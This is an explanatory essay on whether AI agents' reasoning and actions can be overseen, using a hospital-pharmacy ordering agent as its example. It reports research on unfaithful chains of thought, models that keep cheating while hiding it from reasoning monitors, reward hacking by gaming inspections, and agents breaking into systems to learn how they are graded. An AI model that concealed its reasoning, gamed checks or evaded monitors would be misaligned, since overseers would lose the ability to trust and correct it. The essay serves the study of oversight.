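The second step matters most because, if the agent's actions didn't depend on the stored sentences, people could read a sensible plan while the agent did something else. Some runtimes build in this dependence. In CaMeL, for example, the system executes the same program that people can inspect as the plan. People still can't tell from the program why the model chose one plan over another.

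The claim about goals is also less accurate now that developers train language models extensively with reinforcement learning. An agent can have a goal written in plain language and also have tendencies it learned from a reward, so the written goal only partly determines its behaviour.

### When written reasoning leaves out the reason

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that this text can make an agent look more legible than it is, because the text may be a plausible account produced after the fact. The text travels through the same channel as the tool calls, but the runtime executes only the tool calls and doesn't check that the stated reasons produced them.

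Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In a second test, the user suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a collection of 13 tasks.

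Later models trained to reason at length did better but still often left out what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

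A similar omission in the pharmacy could be hard to notice. Suppose the agent favours the first wholesaler on its list but writes that it chose the one with the best delivery record. The pharmacist might check that record, find it good and approve the purchase. Rearranging the list and running the request again would reveal the real influence, which the pharmacist could not find by reading the explanation more carefully.

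These experiments used influences that a model could follow without writing anything down. For a long calculation, though, the model may need the text to hold intermediate results. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that reasoning is much harder to hide when a model needs the text to complete the task. The pharmacist could therefore rely on written reasoning more to reveal a complicated plan to get around a spending limit than to reveal a slight preference between two wholesalers.

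### How well monitoring works and how training changes it

Written reasoning can help a monitor even when it is incomplete. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by having one language model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cases they studied when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

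OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments. As before, reading the reasoning worked much better than examining only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could solve problems while following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This suggests the model would have had trouble disguising its reasoning on request. However, more capable models have appeared since, and a model might omit something from its reasoning even if it cannot follow detailed instructions about style.

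Text from an agent can also mislead a reviewer who treats it as a justification. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' result, because their monitor searched the reasoning for signs of cheating rather than treating it as a justification. A pharmacy could use both methods, with one program checking each order against the pharmacist's request and another searching the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble.

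The effect of training depends on what the developer rewards. Rewarding only the outcome puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training at first made models mention the hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. *Monitoring Monitorability* found no substantial loss of readability from reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using.

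Rewarding the reasoning itself is riskier. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions avoiding the pharmacist's review, the model can escape the penalty by dropping the plan or by leaving it out of the text. The penalty treats both the same unless another check reveals what the model did. Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure of this kind could produce models that kept cheating but no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

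Developers may find this pressure hard to avoid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its models, Mowshowitz says that the company has exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A hospital that relies on an agent's reasoning would therefore need to know how the supplier trained the model, and it cannot learn this by inspecting the runtime.

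Zhu and Cai call an agent's autonomy verifiable only if people can check whether it succeeded, followed the rules and caused important side effects, using evidence other than the agent's own account. For an agent that orders drugs for a hospital pharmacy, that evidence would include shelf counts, the wholesaler's records and reports from the wards. It would show whether an order was harmful even if the agent's reasoning looked sound, though sometimes only after the drugs had arrived.

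### Reasoning without text

A model might also reason without producing any text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Shibo Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut. Normally, a language model turns its internal state into a word, then uses that word as input when producing the next one. In Coconut, the model uses its internal state directly as the next input for several steps, then returns to words to give its answer.

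A model that reasons in internal states instead of words can pass more information from one step to the next. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, although a model would not use all of them for distinct ideas. Developers could therefore have a performance reason to adopt such methods, even though people can't read the intermediate steps.

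A runtime cannot recover reasoning that the model does not write out, because it can record only what the model sends it. A pharmacy's runtime could still log every tool call, hold every order and enforce every spending limit. Its log would show that the agent compared two wholesalers and chose the slower one, but not the reasoning behind that choice. The runtime could prompt the model for an explanation afterwards, but the model would generate it as new text, which might not match the computation that led to the choice.

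An agent can therefore remain Cartesian in its memory, permissions and tools while its reasoning becomes as hard to inspect as an integrated agent's. If the model also stores its memory in a form that only it can use, as Codex partly does, people can't correct that memory either. Activation probes could recover some information, but a probe for one known pattern is much less informative than a readable plan.

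### Why limits do not give an agent good aims

External limits work even if nobody can read the agent's reasoning. Let F be the set of actions the limits allow, and U the measure that training has led the agent to pursue. A simple model of the agent's choice is

chosen action = the action in F with the highest U

The limits determine F and leave U unchanged. If they work, the agent can do no more harm than the worst action in F could cause. This holds whether the agent is well-meaning, confused or pursuing something its developers would reject.

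Suppose the pharmacy's gateway allows orders worth up to €20,000 a week in total. The agent cannot spend more than that, however bad its aims are. But an agent that aims only to keep the shelves full could spend the whole amount on slow-selling medicines and leave the wards without antibiotics, so the limit does not cap the harm to patients. Lowering it to €2,000 would reduce the waste but could also block orders that patients need.

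Better aims matter most for choices that the limits have to leave open. The hospital cannot write a rule that permits every useful order and forbids every harmful one, because the same order may be right during an outbreak and wasteful a month later. Where the limits leave a choice open, either the agent has to choose in line with the intended purpose or a person has to decide.

Training an agent on outcomes can fail to produce such aims, because the developer has to measure the outcome with a check. Suppose the developer wants patients to get usable medicine, and rewards the agent when a monthly inspection finds enough vials on every shelf. An agent that orders according to need passes 90% of inspections, while one that keeps expired vials on the shelves passes 99%. Training favours the second agent, even though it serves patients worse and nobody taught it to deceive.

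The developer could add an expiry check that gives the agent no reward when it detects the trick. If the check detects it with probability d, the second agent's average reward falls to 0.99 × (1 − d), which is below 0.90 once d exceeds about 9%. Training then favours the agent that orders according to need. But the agent can still learn a shortcut that the check rarely detects. If another shortcut also passes 99% of inspections and the check detects it only 5% of the time, it earns an average of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, so training favours it over ordering according to need, which earns 0.90.

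Developers have seen agents pursue the grade itself. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same difficulty about alignment tests, which check whether a model's aims match those its developers intended. It is hard to tell whether training improved the models' aims or taught them to do well on the tests. Checks kept out of training are more informative, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes them is still selecting for passing.

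### What METR's judgement of low risk rested on

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned aims. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

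The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed. Their judgement is about catastrophic harm, so it doesn't show that oversight fails to prevent smaller accidents such as a wrong order or a deleted file.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also bases its argument partly on what models can do. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act without detection). A lack of observed misbehaviour is more reassuring if a model could not have hidden it. The report's listed limitations include that Anthropic may have underestimated these abilities and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

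If the risk is low mainly because the model has limited capability, a more capable model needs a new safety argument, even if it runs with the same logs, approval screens and stop controls. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from widespread bad aims that it had failed to detect.
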